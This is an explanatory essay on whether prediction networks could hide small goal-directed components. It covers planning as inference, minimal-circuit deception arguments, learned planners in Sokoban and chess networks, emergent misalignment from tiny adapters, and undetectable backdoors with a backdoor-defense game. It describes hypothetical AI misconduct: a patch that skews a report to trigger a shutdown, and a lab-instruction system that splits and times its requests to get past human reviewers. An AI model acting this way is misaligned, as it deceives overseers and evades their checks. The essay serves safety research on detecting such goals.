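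The resemblance between perception and planning may extend to neural hardware. Botvinick and Toussaint discuss a simulated neural network that plans by inference. Some of its units accumulate evidence about rewards until they reach a threshold. Standard models of perception describe decisions about the direction of a moving pattern in the same way, and under some conditions the two processes are mathematically equivalent. So even a detailed account of how units accumulate evidence may fit both perception and planning. The two differ, according to *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, in that perception conditions on past observations, while inferring actions by simple conditioning means conditioning on desired future outcomes.

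### A goal can also be a prior

A planner doesn't need a success variable held at true, so investigators who search a network for one could miss a planner. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) puts the goal into a preference prior, which gives more weight to some future states than to others. Similar priors also make its agents seek information, for instance by checking a cue that reveals which arm of a maze holds the reward.

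Suppose the robot's planner leaves B open but attaches a factor to it that weights success by 0.9 and failure by 0.1. The message to A becomes

(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = (0.74, 0.34),

and the probability of the left door rises from 0.5 to 0.69. No variable is fixed, and the factor (0.9, 0.1) could equally well represent an imperfect sensor that reports success.

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as one process of inference, takes this idea furthest. In *Hierarchical Active Inference*, a preferred outcome is one with a high prior probability, with no separate representation of its value. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* encodes a simulated agent's destination as a prior preference over future observations. Investigators who searched a network like this for something labelled "reward" might find only beliefs. To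 find the goal, they would have to notice that some beliefs about the future are more favourable than the data justify.

### Planning can leave traces in the algorithm

Planning doesn't correspond exactly to diagnosis, and the differences could help investigators. Levine points out that fixing success as true makes a planner too optimistic when outcomes are partly random. The calculation in effect treats good luck as something the planner can choose. Suppose a safe route always has a reward of −1, while a risky one has a reward of 0 half the time and −10 otherwise. The message for the safe route is exp(−1), or about 0.37. For the risky route it is the average of exp(0) and exp(−10), or about 0.50. The planner therefore chooses the risky route with a probability of about 0.58, even though that route's average reward is −5.

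Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, show that planning under uncertainty is a distinct type of inference. They write each type as an optimization problem over probability distributions, with a shared term for fit and a separate term for entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. Ordinary inference counts the joint entropy of the action and the next state, which splits into two parts:

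H(next state, action | state) = H(action | state) + H(next state | action, state).

Planning keeps only the second part. It has no bonus for spreading probability over several actions, so it puts all the probability on the best one. In the two-door example, ordinary inference gives the left door a probability of 0.73, while planning inference gives it 1. For problems with many interacting variables, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues derive a separate algorithm, value belief propagation, with its own objective.

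If a network performs value belief propagation over actions, that is a strong sign that it is computing what to do or predicting what somebody else will do. Finding ordinary message passing is weaker evidence against planning, because a goal-directed network could use a policy that is good but not optimal. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that the other types of inference plan adequately when outcomes are fairly predictable.

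### What a specific match looks like

To use message passing as evidence about goals, investigators have to make falsifiable claims about a network. They need to say what the variables stand for, which variables the network holds fixed and on what grounds, and whether anyone or anything acts on the result, because a generic match to message passing doesn't establish any of this.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) comes closest to meeting the first requirement. It distinguishes causes inside a model from causes in the process that generated its data. The sigmoid theorem concerns only the inside of the model. A specific match has to connect the two kinds of cause.

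The experiment used 45 transformers, each with only 4,051 weights, trained on groups of three symbols. One symbol in each group is a cause, equally likely to be plus or minus. The other two are effects, and each matches the cause with a fixed probability of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. The symbols were shuffled so that their positions didn't reveal their roles. Each model had one context in which it was never trained to infer the cause from both effects. When the matching probability is 0.8, each effect should shift the log-odds of the cause by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the two effects agree, the cause should therefore match them with probability 0.94. If they disagree, they should cancel out, leaving plus and minus equally likely.

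On these untrained cases, the models' errors were about ten times larger than their overall errors, but far smaller than those of a random baseline. The models' predictions also matched the structure of the true graph. For example, once the cause was given, one effect made almost no difference to the prediction of the other. The representations of the symbols separated causes from effects and plus from minus, and a later stage carried a belief about the cause. When Mohammadpour and Franke altered this belief, the predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires. This is good evidence that the models represent these variables, but the graph had only three variables and the researchers knew it in advance.

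Garnier-Brun and colleagues varied the graph by first removing every correlation except each symbol's correlation with the root of the tree. The attention maps became almost uniform. As they restored correlations over longer distances, blocks of matching sizes appeared in the maps, first pairs of neighbours and then larger groups. A description that applies equally to any set of weights couldn't have predicted this change.

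A match between outputs can also be specific if investigators choose the right measure. Agarwal and colleagues mainly compared the entropy of their networks' predictions with the entropy of the exact answer, but they note that different distributions can have the same entropy. A probability of 0.73 for a worn bearing has the same entropy as 0.27, so a network that reversed every diagnosis would pass the entropy test. Their figures for total variation distance are stronger evidence because that measure compares the full distributions.

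If a network's answers match a known posterior, that is evidence against a hidden goal, because fixing a success variable would usually change the answers. With no evidence about the robot's route, the correct probability of the left door is 0.5. A network that fixed "the robot reaches its charger" as true would answer 0.73. If the network answers 0.5, nothing is biasing that answer towards the charger, whether a fixed variable or a preference prior. Researchers can repeat the test with other variables and evidence. Its main weakness is that a network might fix the variable only on inputs they never tried.

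*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* also proves that if a sigmoid transformer gives exact posteriors for all inputs on a declared graph, its feed-forward weights must be w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0, and its attention must select the correct neighbours. This rules out a bias of −5 or any other patch, but only in a sigmoid transformer that is exact on every input. No test can establish that exactness, and the paper's own trained network used ReLU instead of sigmoids. The paper notes that such a network may reach nearly the right outputs by some other internal path.

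A sufficiently specific finding would therefore combine several kinds of evidence. The graph recovered from the network would match the known structure of the data, and interventions would confirm what each variable stands for. The network would hold a variable fixed only if the query or the data supplied its value, and the network's priors about the future would be no more favourable than the data support. Researchers have established parts of this for the small networks above, but no one has done anything comparable for a large inference network, where the true graph is unknown.

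### A model of a planner inside a predictor

A fixed success variable isn't proof of a goal either. Suppose someone asks an inference network which door the robot will take. If the robot plans as described above, the best forecast is 0.73, and the network may well compute it by setting "the robot reaches its charger" to true. The goal is the robot's, and the network is only predicting a consequence of it. A rule against every fixed success variable would therefore reject networks for predicting agents well, which Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to do.

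The non-agency claim depends on whether the action being inferred is the network's own output. In the earlier factory example, staff shut a pump down if the reported probability of a worn bearing passes 0.75. Let R be the network's report, either 0.80 or 0.73, and S the shutdown. The network could harmlessly compute forwards from R to S to forecast the effect of its report. But if it fixed S as true and passed a message back, the message to R would be (1, 0), because only a report of 0.80 causes a shutdown. The network would then report 0.80 whatever the evidence about the bearing. This would be goal-directed computation, even though every step would be ordinary message passing.

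Sometimes the goal lies outside the network. An engineer could query an honest network for the probability that a robot takes the left door, given that it reaches its charger, then send the robot through whichever door is more probable. The network and the engineer's code would together form a planner, even though the network only estimated a probability. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor in an agentic system. In their design, at least, the goal would be in the scaffold, where auditors could read it.

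A goal inside the weights would be harder to find, and a capable message-passing core would make it easier to build. The Predictor is supposed to be able to forecast the effects of its own answers, so its core would probably already represent both R and S. A patch wouldn't need to contain a planner, because it would only have to set S to true on the inputs where it was active, and the core would then compute what to report.

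## How small can a goal-directed component be?

The small size of a patch would be reassuring if goal-directed computation needed many components. In *Open question* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered an extreme case, asking whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can contain a "daemon", an agent with its own goals. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free arrangement of logic gates such as AND, OR and NOT, and its size is the number of gates. A daemon predicts well because only good predictors survive selection, and it may stop predicting well when accuracy no longer serves its goals.

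### The smallest circuit that solves a problem

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit contains no such agents. An agent has to work out whether to predict well, and during selection the answer is always yes. A circuit with that answer built in would make the same predictions with fewer gates. Suppose a circuit uses 1,000 gates to estimate the probability that a bearing is worn, and 300 more for an agent to work out whether an honest estimate serves its goals. Removing those 300 gates wouldn't change the output on any tested input, so the original circuit wasn't the smallest. It would also remove the only part that could have made the circuit stop predicting honestly.

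This argument assumes that prediction and deliberation can be separated, which may be false. In the extreme case, somebody has obfuscated the agent by rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can feasibly work out how. The natural way to prove Christiano's conjecture is to describe a procedure that turns any circuit containing an agent into a smaller one without it, and no efficient procedure can do this for an obfuscated agent. The conjecture could still be true, because obfuscation normally makes a circuit larger, so a smaller and cleaner circuit would exist even if nobody could find it. But its existence would be of little help to investigators who have only the obfuscated version.

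Readers of the essay also proposed counterexamples, including a circuit that has to predict what a person will answer after n steps of thought, for any n up to a maximum k. The obvious design chains k copies of a one-step simulator and adds a selector that picks the nth result. A smaller design omits the selector and always outputs the last result. This is accurate if the person resolves never to change their answer during the extra steps on any input that might come up while the circuit is being selected. On other inputs, the simulated person could use those steps to pursue their own goals.

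The reply was that if the extra steps never change the answer, a one-step simulator is just as accurate and even smaller. This defeats the construction, but a more general worry remains that some predictions may require simulating an agent, in which case even the smallest circuit contains one. The agent could then affect the answers to other queries that don't require the simulation.

Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, gave a more systematic negative answer in 2019. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* considers tasks such as classifying an image according to a supplied set of training examples. If there are many tasks of this kind, the smallest circuit that handles them all may be one that learns, meaning that it searches for a good policy for the task at hand and then runs it. Suppose that on at least one task, this search finds a deceptive policy.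 Hubinger then merges the whole family into a single task, which begins by choosing one member at random. If there are N members, then

expected reward on the merged task = (reward on task 1 + … + reward on task N) / N.

A circuit reaches a given score on the merged task exactly when it reaches the same average score over the family, so the same circuit is the smallest for both. A single task can therefore have a smallest circuit that behaves deceptively, so searching only for small circuits doesn't guarantee a safe result.

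The merging step is sound, but one commenter noticed that it would work for any property, not just deception. The conclusion therefore depends on the premises, and other readers doubted that the smallest circuit would learn at all. It might instead store the answers in a table or contain good heuristics for each task. Hubinger replied that a table grows with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm doesn't. If a table needs 50 gates per task and a learner needs 10,000 in total, the learner is smaller once there are more than 200 tasks. This reply works well against the table, but less well against heuristics that cover many tasks. The argument doesn't establish that small circuits contain agents, but it makes agents hard to rule out by size alone.

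A proof in either direction wouldn't transfer directly to trained networks, because they aren't minimal circuits. Engineers fix the number of layers and weights before training, which changes only the weights' values. An idle neuron doesn't hurt the network's performance, so there is no general pressure to remove it. In their arithmetic study, Nikankin and colleagues replaced more than 98 per cent of the neurons in the later layers with averages, and the models still answered most questions about an operator. Training tends to favour simple functions, for example by using the same weights at every position in a text, but a simple function needn't be a small circuit. Hubinger argues that the kind of learning his counterexample relies on could arise in many realistic environments, but he doesn't estimate how large the component responsible for it would be. So we need measurements to find out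 how much room a goal-directed component takes up.

### A planner with 1.29 million weights

Games provide the clearest measurements, because researchers can compare a network's internal plan with the moves it later makes. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one move to the next and has only 1.29 million weights. Its three main layers run three times each before every move, giving nine layers of sequential computation. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels, with rewards for placing boxes and a penalty of 0.1 for each step, without building in a planning procedure.

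The network learned to plan anyway. A simple probe of its memory predicted which way boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90 per cent accuracy. When the researchers edited the memory to change a box's planned direction, the network acted accordingly in 49 per cent of cases. In 82.5 per cent of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked. The network sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60 per cent faster during those detours than at other times. However, the researchers found no mechanism that evaluates several plans and picks the best, and concluded with low confidence that there was none.

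A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explained much of the mechanism. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means a box or the player will move from that square in a particular direction. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend these moves into paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls contribute negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. This suppression is a way of choosing between plans, which the earlier study had failed to find.

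To test the labels, the researchers erased the information each group of channels carried over from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so group size doesn't fully explain the difference. Of the 37 non-path channels, 16 hold the next action or the positions of objects, and the researchers found no pattern in the remaining 21. They describe their account as partial, and the unlabelled channels may explain some of the 10.5 per cent drop.

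They also present the network as proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the term mesa-optimization for cases in which a learned model is itself an optimizer. The Sokoban network fits this description fairly well, and its learned objective differs slightly from its reward. Training penalized every step, but the path channels don't record path length. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths only because that path connects to the target first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer one.

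This planner takes up most of its own network, so it isn't a patch there, but its 1.29 million weights would be about 0.016 per cent of a language model with 8 billion. If investigators had explained 99.9 per cent of that model's weights, the rest could still hold six Sokoban planners. Planning in practice would take more weights than this comparison suggests, because this planner's world is a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves. A planner that dealt with pumps, factories and staff would need a model of those things, which could add a very large number of weights unless the network already had one.

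### Look-ahead in a chess network

The Sokoban network learned by acting. The network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, is closer to an inference network, which learns by predicting. The engine combines this network with an explicit search over moves, and developers train the network's policy output to predict which moves the search will favour. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights, 15 layers and 24 attention heads per layer, and it treats each square of the board much as a language model treats a token.

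The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one didn't. Each player's turn counts as one move, so the third move is the solver's second turn. In layer 10, they replaced the activation on the third move's destination square with the activation from a slightly altered board. This reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. When they made the same replacement on unrelated squares, the largest effect averaged 0.55. A probe also predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

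One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. The researchers set one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention entries to zero, in this head. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, this reduced the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Erasing the head's other 4,095 entries had a much smaller effect. The researchers also found 78 heads whose attention follows the legal moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and which seem to help work out the consequences of a future move. They couldn't describe the network's algorithm precisely, and they didn't test whether it compares different lines of play.

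*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network considers more than one line of play, and that information about future moves extends as far as the seventh move, though only faintly. The mechanism varied greatly with the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move. In some other types, no single head had a strong effect, so look-ahead there may be spread over many heads or be absent.

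There is also some evidence of planning in language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an analysis which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents where a line should end before it writes the words that lead there. This planning covers only one line, and it is compatible with honest prediction, since the people who wrote the model's training text also planned their lines. Similarly, the chess network's look-ahead helps it predict which moves a search will choose, and winning becomes the network's own goal only if we let it choose moves.

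Later work on the same chess network shows that a small component may be enough to override a capable core. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded the network's top-ranked move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. In their more general set of puzzles, 63 per cent of the abandoned solutions still ranked first just before the final feed-forward layer, so much of the change happens there. Based on the dimensions Jenner and colleagues give, that layer has about 1.6 million weights, or 1.4 per cent of the network.

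Most of the abandoned solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in layer 13 to place less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. They conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the result of look-ahead. This preference seems harmless, since the final layer improves the network's play in general. The researchers don't know in detail how the weights implement the preference. But a late component can override the core's answer without doing any look-ahead, and investigators who had explained only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move.

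### A patch that uses the core's predictions

A goal-directed patch in an inference network may need even less than this. The patch described earlier set the shutdown to true and let the core compute the report. A patch that can read the core's predictions needs only a preference among the predicted outcomes and a way to favour some answers, and it doesn't have to interfere with the core.

Take the vibrating pump again. The core's honest estimate is 0.73, or log-odds of 0.98, and the factory shuts a pump down when the report passes 0.75. Suppose the core also predicts what the staff will do. It gives a shutdown a probability of 0.10 if the network reports 0.73 and 0.90 if the network reports 0.80. (Staff sometimes act on other grounds or overlook a report, so neither figure is 0 or 1.) A patch compares these two predictions and adds

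0.5 × (probability of shutdown after 0.80 − probability of shutdown after 0.73)

to the log-odds of a worn bearing, or nothing if the difference is negative. Here it adds 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40, which raises the report to 0.80.

| Factory's response | Shutdown after 0.73 | Shutdown after 0.80 | Patch adds | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuts down above 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Ignores the reports | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.73 |
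| Shuts down above 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.73 |

This is goal-directed computation, because the addition depends on what the report would bring about. It is also small enough that one neuron could do it, with two incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the core had a million neurons and each prediction had its own neuron, specifying which two neurons to read would take about 40 bits, or 5 bytes.

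The last row shows a limit of such a small patch. A more capable one would add a little over 0.75, because a report above 0.85 would still cause a shutdown. To find that amount, it would have to compare predictions for more candidate reports. The number of comparisons grows with the number of options the patch compares, but not with the complexity of the factory, because the core handles that.

The reuse argument depends on the predictions being available when the patch needs them. Estimating the state of a bearing doesn't obviously require a network to predict how staff would react to each possible answer. If the core doesn't make these predictions, the patch must cause it to, which takes more machinery. The core also has to finish them in an earlier layer than the patch, and in a form that the patch can use. Predictions that the core made only when somebody asked for them would be much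 harder to exploit. The argument therefore gives a lower limit on the size of a goal-directed patch in a favourable case, but doesn't show that such patches are common.

### How far a small change can redirect a network

No one has found a patch like this in an ordinary inference network. But experiments on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) show that very small changes can redirect mechanisms the model already has. Many of these experiments use low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights alone and add a restricted change to some of the weight matrices. The most restricted kind, a rank-1 adapter, responds to one direction in a layer's input and adds one fixed direction to the layer's output. A rank-1 change to a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix involves 10,000 numbers, compared with 25 million for an unrestricted change.

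Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. They used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7.6 billion weights to solve mathematical problems, but training adjusted only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Accuracy on a set of school-level word problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent. Average accuracy over six sets of problems, most of them harder, rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent. Training all the weights raised it to 55.2 per cent. Thirteen numbers can't hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have seen similar problems in its original training.

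Each of the 13 numbers controls a fixed pattern of changes across many matrices rather than a single weight, so the change takes very little information to describe but is spread throughout the network. An investigator who expected a small change to be confined to a few neurons would miss it. Ordinary rank-1 adapters are easier to locate. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that rank-1 adapters in every layer of a 32-billion-weight model recovered 73 to 90 per cent of the improvement in reasoning from full fine-tuning. The adapters had 448 components in total, and the researchers could track the activity of each as a single number.

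The same method can make a model behave badly. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. In the original demonstration, fine-tuning GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws made about 20 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Some recommended violence to make quick money. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause the effect. An adapter with 10,000 numbers would be less than a millionth the size of a model with 14 billion weights.

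Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on a model of that size, training one rank-1 adapter on risky financial advice. Across 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, the rate of misaligned answers rose sharply, as Turner and colleagues had found. About 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to reverse the effect, and the model then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, they could make the model misaligned again. They conclude that the effect is real but depends heavily on superficial features of the data.

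There is better evidence on why such a small change has broad effects. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a 32-billion-weight model on the insecure code. When they trained only a low-rank adapter, 3.4 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent when they trained all the weights. Their explanation is that the model already has a direction in its activations that corresponds to a misaligned character. On this account, strengthening that direction is the easiest way for a restricted change to reduce the training error, while a change to all the weights has enough freedom to learn the code without the character.

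They tested the idea by taking the direction from one model and adding it to another that shared only its original training. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 2.8 per cent, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. In a model with a much stronger effect, removing its own direction cut the rate from 21 to 10 per cent, so the direction explains only part of the effect. The results come from one family of models, and some from a single training run. Domingues and colleagues still describe the cause of emergent misalignment as contested.

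These experiments support the reuse argument because the change was small, and it was small because the model already contained what the new behavior required. They are much weaker evidence about hidden goals. Researchers caused the misalignment with harmful training data and could detect it with a handful of ordinary questions, whereas a hidden goal might affect only rare inputs. The experiments also don't show that the models chose their answers to bring about a result. A model that imitates a malicious character may recommend a reckless investment whether or not anyone will follow the advice.

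### Goals spread over many patches

The arithmetic studies suggested that components which look unrelated can belong to one computation. Such a computation may be goal-directed. The kernels in the Sokoban network together solve puzzles that take dozens of moves, but no single kernel makes a plan. Investigators who studied the kernels separately could accurately describe each as a local rule about boxes and walls.

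A thought experiment about deception extends the point to combinations that never occurred in training. An AI system designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it to suppress any reasoning that resembles deception. The system finds that long instructions lead to delays, which happen because people review them. The suppression stops it from reasoning about how to avoid review. But it has learned a general method to use when it is stuck. It restates the problem as an abstract network of nodes and connections, searches for a solution and translates the result back. Here the solution is to send a dozen small requests first and the long one on a particular weekday. The instructions then get past the reviewers, although no step in the reasoning resembled deception.

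The argument is that avoiding review would help the system achieve its objective. A good problem-solver is likely to discover such facts somehow, and its developers can't fully prevent this without also removing abilities they want. Checking each method separately would reveal nothing wrong, because each is harmless and useful in most of its applications.

The main objection is that combinations of patches rarely steer towards an outcome unless something has selected them for it. Suppose a factory shuts down a pump when a network's estimated probability of a worn bearing reaches 0.75, and three unrelated patches each add 0.05 to the log-odds. One patch raises the estimate from 0.73 to 0.74, two leave it just below 0.75, and all three raise it to 0.756, so the shutdown takes all three. But the patches aren't pursuing the shutdown, because they don't respond to whether it happens. If the factory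 moved its threshold to 0.85, they would still add 0.15 and the pump would keep running.

Adding more patches doesn't change this. If 100 patches each add or subtract 0.05 at random, their total is typically about 0.5 in either direction, which can easily push a single estimate across the threshold. But the direction would vary from record to record, and the chance that it favoured a shutdown on 20 records in a row would be about one in a million. A shared bias, such as a tendency to overestimate wear, would be more consistent, but it too would stay the same if the factory changed its response.

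In the thought experiment, the combination is selected by a system that already has an objective and searches for ways to achieve it. The thought experiment is therefore a good reason not to clear an agent by checking its parts one at a time, but it gives little reason to think that corrections in a predictor without an objective would combine to form one. The Sokoban kernels didn't fit together by chance either, because training rewarded the whole network for solving levels. The objection holds for an inference network only if neither its training nor a search in its core has favoured combinations of patches for their effects on the world.

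## Can inspection show that a patch is harmless?

A goal-directed patch could be as small as one neuron, so investigators can't conclude that a patch is harmless just because it is small. They would have to inspect it, either by testing how the network responds to different inputs or by reading the weights. Cryptographers have studied a very hard version of this task, in which an adversary has hidden a backdoor in the network. A backdoor changes a model's output on special inputs, called triggers, and almost nowhere else. If somebody had deliberately added the neurons that raise the pump network's log-odds by 0.4 for one factory, those neurons would be a backdoor, and that factory's records of vibrating pumps would be the triggers.

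The main results are theorems, so they apply even to inspection methods nobody has invented yet. But each theorem holds only for the networks and adversaries it assumes, and these differ in several ways from an inference network whose patches arose in ordinary training.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one just by submitting inputs and reading outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish them even with a full description of the model, including every weight. A test is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size.

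Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an adversary can meet both standards. Their black-box guarantee covers any classifier, if secure digital signatures exist. Their white-box guarantee covers two types of network with a single hidden layer, and it holds even if the inspector also has the training data. It depends on the assumption that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* called extending this to deep networks the big open question, because training adjusts every layer of such a network and proofs about it are much harder.

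Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, gave a partial answer. Their white-box guarantee covers a restricted class of deep networks and holds even against inspectors with unlimited computing power. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Under these conditions, the total variation distance between the backdoored networks and the clean ones is small. An inspector who receives one network, equally likely to be clean or backdoored, can guess correctly with probability at most

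1/2 + (total variation distance)/2.

If the distance were 0.05, the best possible test would be right 52.5 per cent of the time. The distance shrinks as the first layer compresses more, but it doesn't reach zero. Bogdanov and colleagues haven't calculated it for specific networks.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) concludes that no backdoor detector can work universally without assumptions about the adversary or the data. To show that a patch is harmless, investigators therefore need to know something about it in advance, such as what kind of function it computes or how it got there.

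### A game between an attacker and a defender

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied an easier task for the defender than certifying a whole model. Their defender judges one input at a time while the model is in use. For the pump network, the defender would have to decide whether a backdoor has changed the answer for the current record. This is possible in some cases where nobody could certify the network in advance.

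The game uses functions that output yes or no, such as one that outputs yes when the network's report for a record is high enough to shut the pump down. Everyone knows which class the functions come from, for instance all networks with a particular architecture.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution selects one input as the trigger.
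3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must disagree with the original on the trigger, and the two may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either the original function and a new random input, or the backdoored function and the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects the input, after reading the full description of the function and collecting as many examples of its answers as necessary.

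The defender wins by accepting an input to the original function or by rejecting the trigger. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The defender's confidence is the probability of winning that their method guarantees against every attacker.

The random draw in step 2 is essential, and so is its timing. Suppose there are a million equally likely records, and each network in the class orders a shutdown for exactly one of them. Now suppose the attacker breaks the rules and chooses both networks after the draw. The attacker's "original" network orders a shutdown for the trigger, and the "backdoored" network orders one for some other record, picked at random. The attacker has therefore removed an exception at the trigger instead of adding one, and the two networks disagree on only two records in a million. Whichever network the coin flip selects, the defender receives a network with one random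 exception and a record that is almost certainly unrelated to it, so no method can beat guessing.

Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to an original network before the trigger is drawn at random. This breaks the symmetry between the two functions, because the original's one exception has only a one-in-a-million chance of being the trigger. If it isn't, the backdoored network has to order a shutdown for the trigger. The defender can therefore nearly always win by rejecting any record for which the network orders a shutdown.

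### How often the defender can win

The answer depends on how flexible the class is. Its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. A lookup table with free entries for 10,000 records and fixed answers elsewhere has a VC dimension of 10,000. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can achieve a confidence of at best

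max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC dimension × ε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Their full proof gives explicit constants. The shortfall from certainty never has to exceed 15 × VC dimension × ε, and an attacker can always force it to be at least half of (VC dimension − 1) × ε, until the defender is reduced to guessing.

If the VC dimension is 10,000 and ε is one in a million, their product is 0.01, and the defender's best possible confidence is between 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 and 1 − 0.005 = 0.995. If ε rises to one in 10,000, the product is 1, and a skilled attacker can limit any defender's confidence to almost exactly 1/2.

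The defender reaches 0.85 by relearning the function. In this example, the defender collects 200,000 random inputs with the suspect function's outputs and uses them to predict its output on the input being checked. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the function's actual output. Each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which the original and backdoored functions differ, so most samples match the original function exactly. Even then, the best learner can be wrong up to 10,000/200,000, or 5 per cent, of the time. After accounting for the vote, the proof limits the defender's failure rate to 10 per cent for the original function and slightly more than 20 per cent for the backdoored one, an average of about 15 per cent.

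The method works because a function with a backdoor that affects very few inputs has to be an unusual member of its class, and relearning tends to produce a more typical one. It fails if the class has no typical pattern, as with lookup tables whose entries are arbitrary. The other entries in such a table don't indicate the correct answer for the trigger, so an altered entry looks like any other.

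The Alignment Research Center, which devised the game, says in its summary *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. A network with 8 billion weights would therefore need an ε of about one in 800 billion to get the same guarantee of 0.85. This is probably too pessimistic, because learning usually works much better in practice than VC theory predicts, and a defence based on learning would too. The Center also argues that ε would have to be small in any case, because if training used roughly as many examples as the model has weights, more frequent deviations would come up repeatedly and training would remove them. This assumes that the deviations increase the training error.

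### When computing time is limited

The learner in this proof takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large network. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked what a defender can do in polynomial time. A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can recover any function in it from examples, to any chosen accuracy. Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the same voting method with the faster learner.

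A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least in an idealized model where programs can consult a shared source of random answers. One such class closely resembles a core with a patch. Each function in it follows a random-looking rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, except on one input, for which the function's description lists a separate answer. The defender only has to check whether the given input is the listed exception, which doesn't require learning the rule.

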